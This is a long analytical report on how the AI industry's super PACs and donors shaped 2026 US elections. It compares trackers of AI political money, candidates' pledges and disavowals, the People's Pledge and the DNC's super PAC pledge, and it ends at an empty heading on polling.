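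Dark money groups are a much bigger obstacle. A spokesperson for Public First Action told ABC News that its allied super PACs would name their donors, but the donor they name is often Public First Action itself. One super PAC that supported Alex Bores listed five donors, according to Campaign Finance Dashboard, a website that displays FEC data. The largest was Public First Action, which gave $2.65 million, more than half the total, and no filing shows where it got the money. Another $740,000 came from the Public First super PAC, whose own donors appear in a separate report.

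The second-largest entry on the list is $979,408 from Bryson Gillette, a consulting firm that was also the super PAC's biggest supplier and received about $9 million from it. The entry is probably a refund for advertising that never ran, but a careless tracker would count it as a political donation.

### What the trackers cover

Public trackers save much of this work, but none was built to check a pledge. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, launched AI Money Watch on June 10. According to Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), the site uses FEC filings to show how much Leading the Future spends in each race and whom it has endorsed. At launch it covered 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates. It does not show whether any of those candidates accepted a donation from an AI executive.

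The site's language could also mislead voters. Demand Progress says the site shows which candidates the super PAC "is buying," but a candidate may be listed because of advertisements that nobody in the campaign requested. The phrase "dark money" in the announcement's title is wrong for most of what the site tracks, because super PACs must name their donors.

Tech Influence Watch is the most useful tracker for judging a pledge because it includes contributions to candidates and parties. White writes in *Colophon* that she attributes a donation to a company if the company gave it or the donor listed the company as an employer. She adds companies and people by hand and corrects obvious misspellings. Her totals include gifts from ordinary employees, so a candidate who accepts money only from them could keep a sensible pledge and still have a large total on her site.

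The Tech Oversight Project's tracker suits readers who want to know how big the industry's operation is, and it can include state committees that the other sites miss. It shows what groups raise and spend, but not who gives to each campaign. Its figures stop on June 12, before the general election campaign.

| Tracker | Best use | Main gaps | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Money Watch | Leading the Future's spending in a particular race | Direct contributions; the rival Public First network | Reading outside spending as money the candidate took |
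| Tech Influence Watch | AI donors' gifts to federal candidates and parties | State races; dark money | Treating ordinary employees' gifts as the company's |
| Tech Oversight Project | The size of the AI industry's political groups | Direct contributions; everything after June 12 | Treating old totals as current |
| Transformer | Employees' donations and transfers between PACs | Groups outside its chosen set; dark money | Missing donors who report another employer or none |

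Transformer updates its tracker every six hours and replaces old reports when a committee files a correction. The tracker also follows donations that pass through an intermediary to the candidate the donor chose, so it is the best of the four for finding individual gifts that a simple search would miss. All these sites are useful for finding suspicious donations, but an accusation that a politician broke a pledge should rest on the filing itself.

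### Ocasio-Cortez's own filings

Ocasio-Cortez asked other politicians to refuse AI money, so it is fair to ask whether her own campaign would meet the same standard. Her campaign is unusually hard to check because so many people give to it. In 2025 she raised more money from individuals than any other House candidate, according to the FEC (2026).

| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for Congress, 2025 | Amount |
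|---|---|
| Total receipts | $23,658,045 |
| From individuals | $23,345,864 |
| From PACs and other committees | $12,050 |
| Remaining receipts | $300,131 |
| Spending | $13,983,781 |
| Cash at the end of the year | $13,408,910 |

The first four figures come from the FEC's summary of House campaigns, except the remainder, which is what is left after subtracting the two kinds of contribution. Her balance at the end of 2024, plus receipts and minus spending, matches the final balance to within a dollar. The remainder could include transfers from joint committees, which a checker should look up, but bank interest on a balance of this size could explain most of it.

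She easily passes under a narrow definition that counts only money from AI companies' PACs. PACs and other committees supplied about 0.05 percent of her receipts, and almost certainly not all of that came from the AI industry. OpenSecrets found in October 2025 that she had taken nothing from corporate PACs since her first campaign, and that labor unions gave about three-quarters of her PAC money in the 2024 cycle. The pattern continued into 2026. Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in New York's 14th Congressional District* shows that she raised another $4.1 million in a quarter, with 99.87 percent coming from individuals and about $5,300 from all other sources.

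A broad definition, which also counts gifts from people who work for or invest in AI companies, is much harder to apply. The FEC's summary does not divide individual donations by employer, and the employer field is often uninformative. On June 9, 2026, two weeks before her primary, Ocasio-Cortez's campaign reported three recent gifts worth $8,000 in the FEC's *48-Hour Notice of Contributions/Loans Received* (2026). All three donors listed themselves as "Not Employed." They may well be retired, but an investor or an executive's spouse could write the same thing. In the 2024 cycle, nearly 70 percent of her money came from small donors, and her reports do not have to name most of them.

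Tech Influence Watch provides a rough ceiling on how much AI money Ocasio-Cortez received. She is not among the top 50 recipients of money from the AI donors it tracks, and the 50th received $105,672. Her total must be lower than that, so it is less than 0.5 percent of what she raised in 2025 alone. The true figure is unlikely to be zero. Her average donation was about $20, so her campaign received something like a million donations that year, and some surely came from programmers at Google or OpenAI.

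Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, is a better example of how much the definition can matter, because Tech Influence Watch gives an exact figure for him. He is on End Citizens United's list of politicians who refuse corporate PAC money, so his total should be zero under the narrow definition, but it is $112,750 under the broad one. That is about as much as 16 people could give at the legal maximum. A checker would need to go through the donors' occupations in his Schedule A to learn how much of it he would have to return under a pledge that exempts ordinary employees.

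## Responding to support a candidate did not ask for

A campaign cannot return a super PAC's advertisement as it would a check, and the candidate often learns about the ad only after the group has bought it. A candidate who doesn't want the help has several options, all imperfect.

| Response | Legal limits | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | None | The ads continue, and opponents can present the silence as consent |
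| Welcome the support | The candidate may thank the group but may not help plan its ads | The group may spend more, and the candidate has to answer for its views |
| Disavow the support | None | The ads may continue, but the group can't claim the candidate as a friend |
| Ask the group or the stations to stop | Both may refuse | A group that wants the candidate's goodwill may agree, but stations seldom will |
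| Agree with the opponent on a penalty for outside ads | The agreement binds only the candidates who sign it | Outside advertising can almost disappear, but opponents rarely agree |

The ban on coordination should not stop a candidate from asking a group to stay out of a race. But a candidate who also says which ads would be harmful and which would be tolerable may violate the ban, so a short public request is safer.

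A candidate can legally ask television stations to reject the ad, but this rarely helps. Stations must sell time to federal candidates but may turn down ads from super PACs. They have little reason to refuse paying customers, though the target of a false claim can sometimes get an ad off the air by threatening to sue. A candidate whom the ad praises can't make that threat, and the group can always move its money to YouTube or the mail.

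### Val Hoyle's changing answers

In early May 2026, Leading the Future endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Ritchie Torres of New York and Rob Menendez of New Jersey. All three had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. The day the news came out, a Leading the Future affiliate disclosed spending $275,555 to support Hoyle, who faced a primary on May 19.

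Hoyle was a surprising choice because Leading the Future had supported the attempt to put preemption into the 2025 defense bill, and she had called that attempt "outrageous" and a "Big Tech backroom deal." The ads did not address the subject. One praised her for "standing up to big pharma" and "fighting for local jobs," according to News Times' *I got crushed* (2026), which described the networks' ads as generic.

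Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports how Hoyle responded when the publication asked about the PAC's endorsement of her. She first replied that AI must not harm "labor or people" and that she supported innovation, "but not at the cost of people's well-being." Her spokesperson, Edward Walrod, said she had not sought the endorsement and had learned of it only when the PAC announced it. He added that she does not actively seek support from groups "that do not advance the common good." The replies were plainly unfriendly to Leading the Future, but neither Hoyle nor Walrod said she rejected its support.

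Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment. Soon afterward, Hoyle's office sent a new statement, which it revised several times. In the last version, Hoyle said the network had endorsed her because it was "working to build a broader coalition around AI regulation," and that she could not ignore the industry. She still wanted protection for consumers and a voice for workers, but she now also called for clear federal rules so that the United States would not be "left behind." Leading the Future uses similar language. In the statements Transformer quoted, Hoyle did not say whether she wanted those rules to override state laws.

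Walrod also disclosed that the endorsement followed a questionnaire that Hoyle had filled out for Build American AI, the dark money group that Leading the Future funds. Hoyle may not have asked for an endorsement, but filling out the questionnaire gave an industry group a reason to consider one. Campaigns answer many questionnaires, and her staff may not have known who was behind this one. They also seem to have missed the ads, since Walrod said "There's no finances to necessarily reject here" after Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, had reported spending $292,419 on Hoyle's behalf. Transformer acknowledged that her staff might not have known the two groups were connected.

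It isn't clear why the statement changed. Leading the Future may have complained, or Hoyle's staff may have realized that they insulted a group whose questionnaire she had answered. She hardly needed its help. Her closest challenger, Melissa Bird, had criticized her for taking corporate PAC money and promised to fight data centers, but Hoyle won about 77 percent of the vote to Bird's 19 percent, according to OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster. An immediate disavowal would not have prevented the ads. Citation Needed, which publishes White's tracker, puts the total for the primary at $292,418, so the affiliate had disclosed nearly all of its spending on the day the endorsement became public.

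The other two Democrats said less. Menendez's representatives did not respond to Transformer, and Torres's spokesperson did not answer its specific questions about the endorsement. By not answering, they gave reporters no contradictory statements to compare, and Torres kept the network's help, which exceeded $1 million by August.

### The letter to five House Democrats

On April 15, a coalition wrote to five other House Democrats because it wanted them to break with Leading the Future (LTF) before the network's support became routine. In the letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), the coalition argues that preemption would remove state protections for children, artists and consumers and leave regulation to Trump. It also links the donors to rising energy prices and immigration enforcement, and asks the five to show leadership by "rejecting LTF's endorsement."

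The letter says Leading the Future's money came from Trump allies "atop" Palantir and other companies. This is wrong about Palantir, because the donor was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder but not a current executive. The letter also asks the five to disavow the network's support and to refuse it, but they could only disavow it.

The best-documented response came from the office of Sam Liccardo, whose California district covers much of Silicon Valley. Liccardo did not respond when San José Spotlight asked whether he would reject the endorsement. His spokesperson said the office did not expect him to receive any money from the PAC, and that he would accept preemption only if federal law first provided for transparency, child safety and control of the risks from AI agents. The endorsement probably did not produce that position, because Liccardo had said in March, before he received it, that he was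 exploring a bill to exempt companies from stricter state laws if they met national safety standards.

Liccardo's campaign had already declined the money in private. According to The Information's *How One Silicon Valley Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out*, his staff learned of the endorsement from a reporter in early April. One of them then texted Leading the Future that the campaign would accept the endorsement but did not want the super PAC's financial support. In June, Liccardo said the network was not spending in his race. "So there's nobody who can say, 'Sam's doing their bidding,'" he said. The text may have persuaded Leading the Future not to spend, or the group may never have planned to spend money on a candidate who was almost certain to win.

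Liccardo objects to the size of the sums. His PAC, Innovation for Good, accepts up to $5,000 from people who work at companies such as Google, Oracle and OpenAI, and helps Democrats in close races. He argues that millions of dollars from a few donors repel voters, and that small, public donations help lawmakers and technologists get to know each other. His position is coherent, but it isn't what the coalition wanted, because Leading the Future could still list him as a Democrat it supports.

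Yvette Clarke of New York and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia do not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Clarke had proposed rules for AI systems that affect housing, jobs and credit, according to Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026), so she could have disavowed the network without changing her policies. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Think Big spent $289,695 to support her, and she won her primary.

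The endorsement caused Jimmy Gomez of California trouble in the fall, whatever he told the coalition. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that some OpenAI employees support, would spend $1.2 million against Gomez and two Republicans whom Leading the Future had backed. Gomez's opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, had signed the Bleeding the Future pledge. The fifth recipient, Josh Gottheimer, had less to lose from a disavowal, since Public First supported him too.

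### The People's Pledge

In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown, the Republican incumbent, and Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, did more than object to help from outside groups. GBH's *Warren-Brown pledge keeps attack ads at bay* (2012) reports that the conservative group Crossroads GPS tied Warren to the Occupy Wall Street protests, while the League of Conservation Voters attacked Brown's environmental record. In January the candidates signed an agreement they called the People's Pledge.

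Under the pledge, a candidate who benefited from an outside group's ad, whether it supported them or attacked their opponent, had to give half the ad's cost to a charity the opponent chose. The candidate had three days to pay, and the campaigns did the monitoring themselves (Fandos, *Warren, Brown Sign Pledge to Regulate Third-Party Advertisements*). A $1 million ad buy for Brown would have cost his campaign $500,000. Sitaraman (2016), a law professor who had advised Warren, explains that supporters hold back because the penalty drains the funds of the candidate they want to help. Brown and Warren told the groups in a letter, "Your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help." They also wrote jointly to station managers and enclosed a copy of the pledge (Blue Mass Group, *Warren and Brown sign agreement to fend off third party advertising*, 2012).

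The groups could still legally advertise, and two ran ads supporting Brown. He paid the penalty both times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race*. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported that independent advertising in the race had nearly disappeared by the end of March.

The main study of the pledge comes from the Massachusetts branch of Common Cause, a watchdog group that wants less big money in politics. The group compared the race with three other competitive Senate races that year. Outside groups accounted for 9 percent of spending in Massachusetts, compared with 47 percent in Ohio, 62 percent in Virginia and 64 percent in Wisconsin, according to the Valley Advocate. Part of the gap is because Brown and Warren raised so much themselves, which lowers the outside share. But outside groups also spent far less in dollars, about $8 million in Massachusetts compared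 with an average of $45 million in the other three states.

Four races are too few to prove much, and candidates who can agree on such a pact may differ from those who can't. The timing is stronger evidence, because outside groups had been running ads before the candidates signed, and they returned for the state's special Senate election in 2013, which had no pledge. By early June of that year, PACs and super PACs had supplied a quarter of all spending, according to a Common Cause analysis. The pledge almost certainly kept millions of dollars of outside ads off the air.

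The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most limits on political money, considers that a bad result. Its paper *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (2015) stresses that the First Amendment protects people who pool their money to speak about candidates, and describes the agreement as an attempt to get them to refrain. The pledge does not violate the First Amendment, since no government enforces it, but voters could lose useful criticism if both candidates prefer to avoid a subject. The objection is weaker for ads like the one for Hoyle, which would not have taught anyone in Oregon anything about AI.

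These agreements are rare because both candidates have to expect a benefit, and a candidate whose allies have more money gives up an advantage by signing. GBH's *Markey calls for people's pledge, Gomez balks* (2013) reports that Ed Markey demanded a pledge seconds after winning the Democratic nomination in the 2013 special election, and that Gabriel Gomez, the Republican, refused. HuffPost's *Scott Brown Touted His 'People's Pledge'* reports that Brown opposed a pledge when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, though he had been praising his agreement with Warren the month before. In 2019 Markey, by then the incumbent, wanted an exception for positive ads. A writer at Blue Mass Group (2019), a liberal blog, complained that this would let unaccountable groups back in.

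Candidates also propose the pledge when they expect the other side to refuse. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) found that the demand was as often as not a way to needle an opponent. That year candidates proposed pledges in Senate races in Alaska, Kentucky and New Hampshire, but the signed agreement WBUR mentions was in Rhode Island's Democratic primary for governor. Candidates from the same party may find it easier to agree because they share more voters and the winner will need the loser's supporters in the general election.

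A version for AI money could impose the penalty only for ads from groups that AI donors fund. It would suit a two-person race in which each network favored a different candidate, because each candidate would lose both a supporter and an attacker. Keeping Leading the Future out might also keep out Public First, which Brad Carson told The Information would enter any competitive race in which Leading the Future spent money. The agreement would be harder to apply in a crowded primary, because an attack on one candidate can help several others and it isn't obvious who should pay. It would also need an exception for sham ads, or a hostile group could buy a useless ad "supporting" a candidate to trigger the penalty.

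### When a disavowal means something

Without such an agreement, a cynical candidate can benefit from a super PAC's ads and take credit for rejecting them. Voters have good reason to be suspicious if the candidate disavows the ads only after the election, or if the campaign keeps donations from the group's funders. Jack Schlossberg, who ran against Alex Bores in New York, told voters he had not accepted AI PAC money. Transformer pointed out that his campaign had taken a donation from Ron Conway, an OpenAI investor who funds a PAC affiliated with Leading the Future. Schlossberg could have returned the donation.

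A clear disavowal can still hurt the network. Josh Vlasto told Axios that the endorsements of Hoyle, Torres and Menendez were part of building "a broad coalition of policymakers" from both parties. Critics describe the network as a project of Trump's donors, so it badly needs Democrats who will let it count them as part of that coalition. Hoyle's final statement helped the network by repeating its explanation for endorsing her. Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois House, instead told the *Chicago Tribune* that he did not want support from Making Our Tomorrow, the committee that Meta funds. The committee could still advertise for him, but it could hardly present him as an ally.

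A refusal like Kendrick's should hurt a network most in safe seats, where AI money often goes. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that Leading the Future was mostly supporting candidates in safe seats. Like Fairshake before it, the network is probably spending there to gain goodwill and victories it can cite later. A public rejection removes the goodwill. In a close race, the network wants the candidate to win the seat, so it will probably keep advertising whatever the candidate says.

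A disavowal is therefore worth making even if the ads continue, but it has to be specific. It should name the network's affiliates as well as Leading the Future, since Hoyle's office overlooked almost $300,000 from Think Big. It should also ask the group to stop the ads, and the campaign should return any direct contributions from the group's main donors. The candidate should say whether federal law should override state AI laws, and publish any answers they have already given to an AI group's questionnaire.

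## Running without the money when opponents have it

A candidate who rejects AI donations and ads may lose to an opponent who accepts them. The same could happen to a whole party. If Democrats refuse AI money and Republicans accept it, donors have less reason to stay on good terms with both parties, and more of their money goes to Republicans. Losing a few close races could then keep Democrats from controlling Congress and passing a law to regulate the industry.

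Dan Pfeiffer, a former adviser to President Obama, made this argument about super PACs in general in November 2026. Political Wire's *Should the DNC Ban Super PACs?* (2026) quotes him as writing that as long as the *Citizens United* ruling stands, Democrats must "fight fire with fire and compete with every legally available tool." He was criticizing a new Democratic National Committee (DNC) pledge that requires presidential primary candidates to denounce super PACs. Pfeiffer thought it strange to make the eventual nominee denounce these groups in the primary, only to embrace them in the general election. He also suspected that the party's public stand would make it harder for Democratic super PACs to raise money.

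Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, and other Democrats also questioned whether candidates could safely denounce super PACs while outside groups remained free to attack them, according to *Democrats Worried DNC's Super PAC Pledge Could Leave Candidates Defenseless* (Chastain, 2026), a post on a conservative blog. In *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs*, Greenwood (2026) reports that Rob Flaherty, the deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, called the pledge's intention "admirable" but worried that negative ads could overwhelm candidates. Flaherty added that the pledge could favor candidates rich enough to pay for their own campaigns.

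The argument is weaker for AI money than for super PAC money as a whole, at least on the evidence of 2026. The AI super PACs put very little of their money into contested general election races, and the Democrats' House and Senate committees could easily have replaced what AI donors gave them. But the donors could spend far more in 2028 if Democrats turned them away. Alex Bores, the New York Democrat whom Leading the Future attacked, told NOTUS that $100 million was like a venture capital investment for the network's backers, because their returns could be trillions. If he is right, their 2026 spending is a poor guide to what they would spend to keep a hostile party out of power.

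### What the Democratic National Committee's pledge requires

The DNC announced its Presidential Primary Fair Campaign Practices Pledge on November 23, 2026. Democrats running for president must sign it to take part in the party's 12 primary debates, which begin in June 2027. Signers promise to denounce any super PAC or 501(c)(4) nonprofit that pays for "television, radio, digital, billboard, or mail advertising" promoting them or opposing their Democratic rivals.

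The DNC's *2028 Democratic Primary Process* relies on rival campaigns to monitor ads. Each campaign names one person who may report an ad, and the DNC decides whether it must be denounced. If the ad supports a candidate, only that candidate has to denounce it, but if it attacks one, all of the target's Democratic opponents must. The DNC supplies a standard statement for candidates to complete and posts the complaints, rulings and denunciations online. A candidate who misses the deadline cannot debate until they comply.

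The DNC's summary does not mention AI or any other industry. The pledge covers every super PAC, so it would apply to those of Leading the Future and Public First if they advertised in the presidential primary. The committee was similarly neutral in April, when it passed a general resolution against dark money after a panel voted down one that singled out AIPAC, Common Dreams (2026) reported.

A signer may also keep direct contributions from AI donors, so someone could accept the legal maximum from each of Leading the Future's backers and still appear in all 12 debates. The pledge closes one indirect route for AI money by banning joint fundraising with party committees until a candidate has effectively won the nomination. *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money* (Moore, 2026) lists other gaps. Ads from trade associations, unions and corporations do not count under the pledge,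 so an AI company could buy the ads itself. Text messages, robocalls and door-to-door canvassing do not count either. The pledge also leaves out House and Senate primaries, where the AI networks were active in 2026.

It does not apply to the general election either, which partly answers Pfeiffer. Outside groups may raise money throughout the primary to use against the Republican nominee. The Democratic nominee might look inconsistent, but earlier nominees won despite that. Otterbein (2026), in *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups*, recalls that Joe Biden's campaign publicly dropped its opposition to super PACs during the 2020 primary, and that a group supporting him launched soon afterward. Obama's team openly promoted a super PAC in 2012. These examples also suggest that candidates may not keep a promise once they need the money.

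The pledge is also easy to obey. A candidate has to denounce each group only once, so a super PAC could run a small ad, wait for the denunciation, and then spend $50 million without the candidate having to denounce it again. One Democratic operative told Greenwood there was "not a chance" the pledge would take super PACs out of the primary. The operative expected super PACs to get more creative, and pointed to the group that ran much of Ron DeSantis's canvassing in Iowa in 2024. *DNC's 2028 dark money crackdown has a problem* (Quarshie, 2026) reports that Ken Martin, the DNC's chair, called the pledge an "imperfect step forward."

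The criticisms that the pledge is toothless and that it will leave candidates defenseless can't both be entirely right. If super PACs ignore the denunciations, a candidate who signs loses almost nothing. Signing is dangerous only if friendly groups stop spending at the candidate's request while hostile ones continue. That could easily happen, because friendly groups care what their candidate thinks. The DNC tries to prevent this imbalance by making all of a target's rivals denounce an attack. But a network that mainly wants to defeat one person, as Leading the Future did with Bores, has no reason to care what the other candidates say.

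The pledge has support well beyond the party's left. The DNC's *WTAS* (2026) quotes endorsements from Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, but also from Jason Crow, one of the Colorado Democrats who promised to make up for their Palantir donations. Sanders wants to extend the rule to House and Senate primaries. Common Dreams reported that Our Revolution, a progressive group, plans to track publicly which candidates stay silent when super PACs help them. This tracking could matter more than the official denunciations, because the DNC acts only when a campaign complains, and two rivals who both have super PACs may prefer not to.

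### The cost in time and cash

The best evidence on the burden of refusing money comes from House Democrats who have given up corporate PAC money. They replace it mainly by calling individual donors. Members told González and Goba that they or their staff spend roughly 10 to 20 hours a week on this. Dave Min of California spends 20 hours a week raising money, some of it in free moments in Washington and the rest on weekends, when he would rather be with his family. He thinks the sacrifice is worth it because members should be "seen as above reproach."

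Pramila Jayapal of Washington spends about two hours a month on fundraising calls. She was one of the first members to refuse corporate PAC money, and most of her donations now come through texts and emails. A House Democrat who spoke anonymously remembered spending about 40 hours a week on fundraising as a first-time candidate. A well-known member with a large email list can therefore refuse the money quite easily, but a newcomer may have to spend most of each working week on fundraising.

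Emily Randall, the Washington Democrat who began taking corporate PAC money after winning her seat in 2024, often had to make fundraising calls during that campaign when she could have been knocking on doors. Her pledge to refuse the money left her less time with the voters it was supposed to impress. The pressure continues in office, because House Democrats pay dues to the party's campaign committee, which uses the money to protect colleagues in close races. One member said it was "really hard" to pay in full without corporate money. The same member decides whether to attend committee hearings partly according to which donors need a meeting, even though the pledge was intended to free legislators from donors.

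Refusing the money is also harder for some candidates than for others. Ocasio-Cortez told González and Goba that women, people of color and people from poorer backgrounds often lack a "personal network of people who have thousands of dollars to give." Ro Khanna, who represents much of Silicon Valley, said he does not consider himself morally superior to colleagues from poorer districts, because he has many more wealthy donors to call.

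Jim McGovern's fundraising gives a rough idea of how much a member of Congress loses by refusing corporate PAC money. The Massachusetts Democrat raised more than $1.1 million for the 2018 election, the last for which he took that money, and more than $750,000 in the first 18 months of the 2026 cycle. At that pace he would raise about $1 million over the full two years, roughly a tenth less than before, and the drop would be somewhat larger after inflation. Most members would probably lose more, because McGovern is a senior Democrat whose speeches attract small donors from across the country.

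Refusing only AI money would cost candidates much less than it cost these members to turn away PACs from every industry. Outside the top 50 recipients in Molly White's tracker, nobody received more than about $1,000 a week from AI donors over two years, and part of that came from ordinary employees, whose donations a sensible pledge would allow. Refusal may also win some votes. According to González and Goba, the progressive think tank Data for Progress found that Democrats who take corporate PAC money do significantly worse against a Republican than those who refuse it.

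Most members worry more about the money that others might spend against them. Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, said that AIPAC, AI and crypto donors want her gone, and that a candidate without enough money will struggle against $30 million. Even if she accepted every check AI executives offered her, she would not come close to that amount.

### Reasons to accept the money

Sam Liccardo, the Silicon Valley Democrat who asked Leading the Future not to spend on his race, makes the best practical case for accepting some AI money. He worries that Democrats drove away an important group of supporters. During the Biden administration, investors such as Marc Andreessen moved to the right and complained about the officials who regulated technology companies and financial markets. When Liccardo arrived in Congress in early 2025, he raised the problem with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader,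 and they hosted an event for about 150 Silicon Valley donors, according to The Information.

That event inspired Innovation for Good, Liccardo's PAC. He invites Democrats from competitive districts to meet founders, investors and engineers, usually about 50 at a time, and each visiting Democrat can raise around $50,000. By June 2026 the effort had raised about $1.1 million for other candidates, with $600,000 coming directly from donors and nearly $500,000 from the PAC. Liccardo says the visits help lawmakers avoid the Biden administration's mistakes, and that he is not looking for "blind subservience to tech."

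Such meetings could be useful, since few members of Congress know much about how AI companies work. But Liccardo could hold them without asking anyone for money. When a meeting doubles as a fundraiser, members hear mostly from people who can afford to donate, and someone who lives next to a data center is unlikely to attend. His PAC may do more to keep donors in the party than to educate its members, which helps the party if those donors would otherwise fund Republicans.

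Other Democrats accept the money, arguing that it need not change their votes. Research on Congress is consistent with this, because the evidence that donors get better access is much stronger than the evidence that they change votes. For example, a super PAC in the Public First network helped Valerie Foushee of North Carolina win her primary, yet she later joined Greg Casar in proposing a tax on large AI companies. She also takes corporate PAC money, but has co-sponsored a bill that would limit contributions to super PACs, including the kind that helped her. Co-sponsoring a bill that is unlikely to pass soon carries little political risk, so this doesn't prove she is independent, though it does show that her donors have not silenced her.

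The money could influence a member's less visible decisions, such as which amendments to push for in committee. Voters usually can't observe these decisions, so a member's own assurance isn't enough. Voters can compare public votes and proposals with what the donors wanted, as with Foushee, but a member who accepts the money is still asking them for some trust.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

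The most expensive test of these arguments was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, ran to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Bores, and Public First spent heavily to support him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

The published totals differ widely. Shortly before the primary, The Information reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $6 million against Bores and Public First more than $4 million for him. In November, Stan put the figures at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. The later figures are better for the race as a whole because super PACs often spend heavily in the final days, and the earlier figures could not include that spending.

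Late spending easily explains the increase for Leading the Future. For Public First, it would have to account for about $11 million. That is possible, since the network's nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, which ended a week after the primary. Part of the gap may also come from how each source counted transfers between groups. Public First's organizations gave about $3.4 million to another super PAC that supported Bores, and reporters might differ on whether to credit that group's ads to Public First.

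Leading the Future spent $8.1 million and kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat went to Lasher, a Democrat who also wants to regulate AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. When Axios asked for comment on the result, Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the network, said it would continue to back candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

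Supporters of AI regulation argue instead that the attacks backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." The attacks made Bores famous, but they also drew Public First into the race, and nobody can separate the effect of voters' anger at the attacks from the effect of $15 million in support.

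That support makes the race a poor example of a candidate standing up to AI money. The conditions on Anthropic's corporate gifts should have kept the company's money out of the ads, but its chief executive and employees of several AI companies had given to Public First's super PAC. When Bores complained about the "oligarchs" attacking him, Lasher replied that a different set of tech oligarchs was funding Bores, which was effective because it was largely true.

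The race doesn't prove that candidates need AI money to win, either. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but its candidate lost. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had predicted that public opinion would matter more than money. He told NOTUS that his side had "$50 million and 85% of the public sentiment," while his opponents had twice the money and 15 percent of the public. In New York, his side had the advantage in both money and public opinion. That advantage probably mattered less than he expected because voters who wanted AI regulation could also choose Lasher.

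If Bores had followed Ocasio-Cortez's reasoning strictly, however, he would have rejected both networks. He could not have stopped Leading the Future's attacks, and Public First might have supported him anyway. If Public First had respected his wishes, he would have faced $8.1 million in attacks with only his own campaign's money. To match that sum, he would have needed more than 2,300 people to give the $3,500 maximum for the primary, or more than 400,000 donations of $20, the average gift to Ocasio-Cortez. He could have managed with somewhat less because candidates pay lower rates for television time than super PACs do. Even so, refusing would have hurt Bores, the industry's main target, far more than it would have hurt an obscure candidate in a safe seat.

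### Shared rules and public money

Small donations can't solve this problem quickly. They work well for people like Ocasio-Cortez, Jayapal and McGovern, who have had years to build a following, but an attack can start within days of a candidate's announcement.

A rule that binds all the candidates in a primary would protect them better than separate promises. In another New York primary in 2026, Brad Lander asked his opponent, Representative Dan Goldman, to sign a new version of the People's Pledge, the 2012 agreement between Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren. Under the new version, a campaign that benefits from a registered PAC's ad must still pay 50 percent of the ad's cost to charity, but the share rises to 75 percent if dark money funded the ad. The American Prospect reported that Goldman instead proposed that both campaigns stop all negative messaging and denounce super PAC spending,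 which would not have required either campaign to pay anything.

Under the 50 percent penalty, Lasher's campaign would have owed charity about $4 million if he had counted as the beneficiary of the attacks on Bores, and Bores's campaign would have owed about $7.5 million for Public First's support. Neither campaign could have paid this easily, so both networks would have had a strong reason to stay out. Without their spending, Bores might have remained in single digits, if Calvin is right about the backlash. A shared rule therefore wouldn't necessarily help the candidate who favors the strictest AI laws.

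Getting rivals to sign is the hard part. Catch Fire Movement's *Candidates who signed the People's Pledge* lists four people, including Lander, and says they challenged their opponents to join them. Parties could apply more pressure. The *People's Pledge Memo*, a legal analysis, argues that state parties may use almost any inducement, including their endorsement process, as long as they don't make the pledge a condition for appearing on the primary ballot. The DNC has done something similar by controlling access to debates, but most House and Senate primaries have no debate important enough for this to work.

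Only a law could bind both Democrats and Republicans. Khanna supports public financing, in which the government provides campaign money so that candidates depend less on private donors. This would reduce the hours someone like Min or Randall spends calling donors and make it much easier to refuse an AI executive's check. But it would not stop a super PAC from spending $8 million against them.

Limits on super PACs would deal with that spending directly. The Congressional Progressive Caucus has made them a priority, and members who take corporate PAC money, including Grace Meng of New York and Mike Thompson of California, have joined Foushee in co-sponsoring the bill that Sanders and Summer Lee wrote. The bill's $5,000 limit would probably survive in court only if the Supreme Court overturned or narrowed the reasoning that led to super PACs in 2010. Until January 2029, any such law would also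 need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

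## Judging whether AI money cost candidates votes

Ocasio-Cortez told politicians that AI money would be "toxic anyway." If she was right, candidates have less reason to fear being outspent, because money that repels voters gives their opponents little advantage. The 2026 elections were the first test of her prediction, but a weak one, because AI donors put little of their money into races still in doubt in November.

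Calling AI money "toxic" could mean that it loses a candidate some votes but is still worth having, because the ads it pays for win more. It could also mean that the money loses more votes than it wins. Ocasio-Cortez presumably meant the second, since she offered it as a reason for a self-interested politician to refuse the money. The polls are almost entirely about the first.

### What voters tell pollsters

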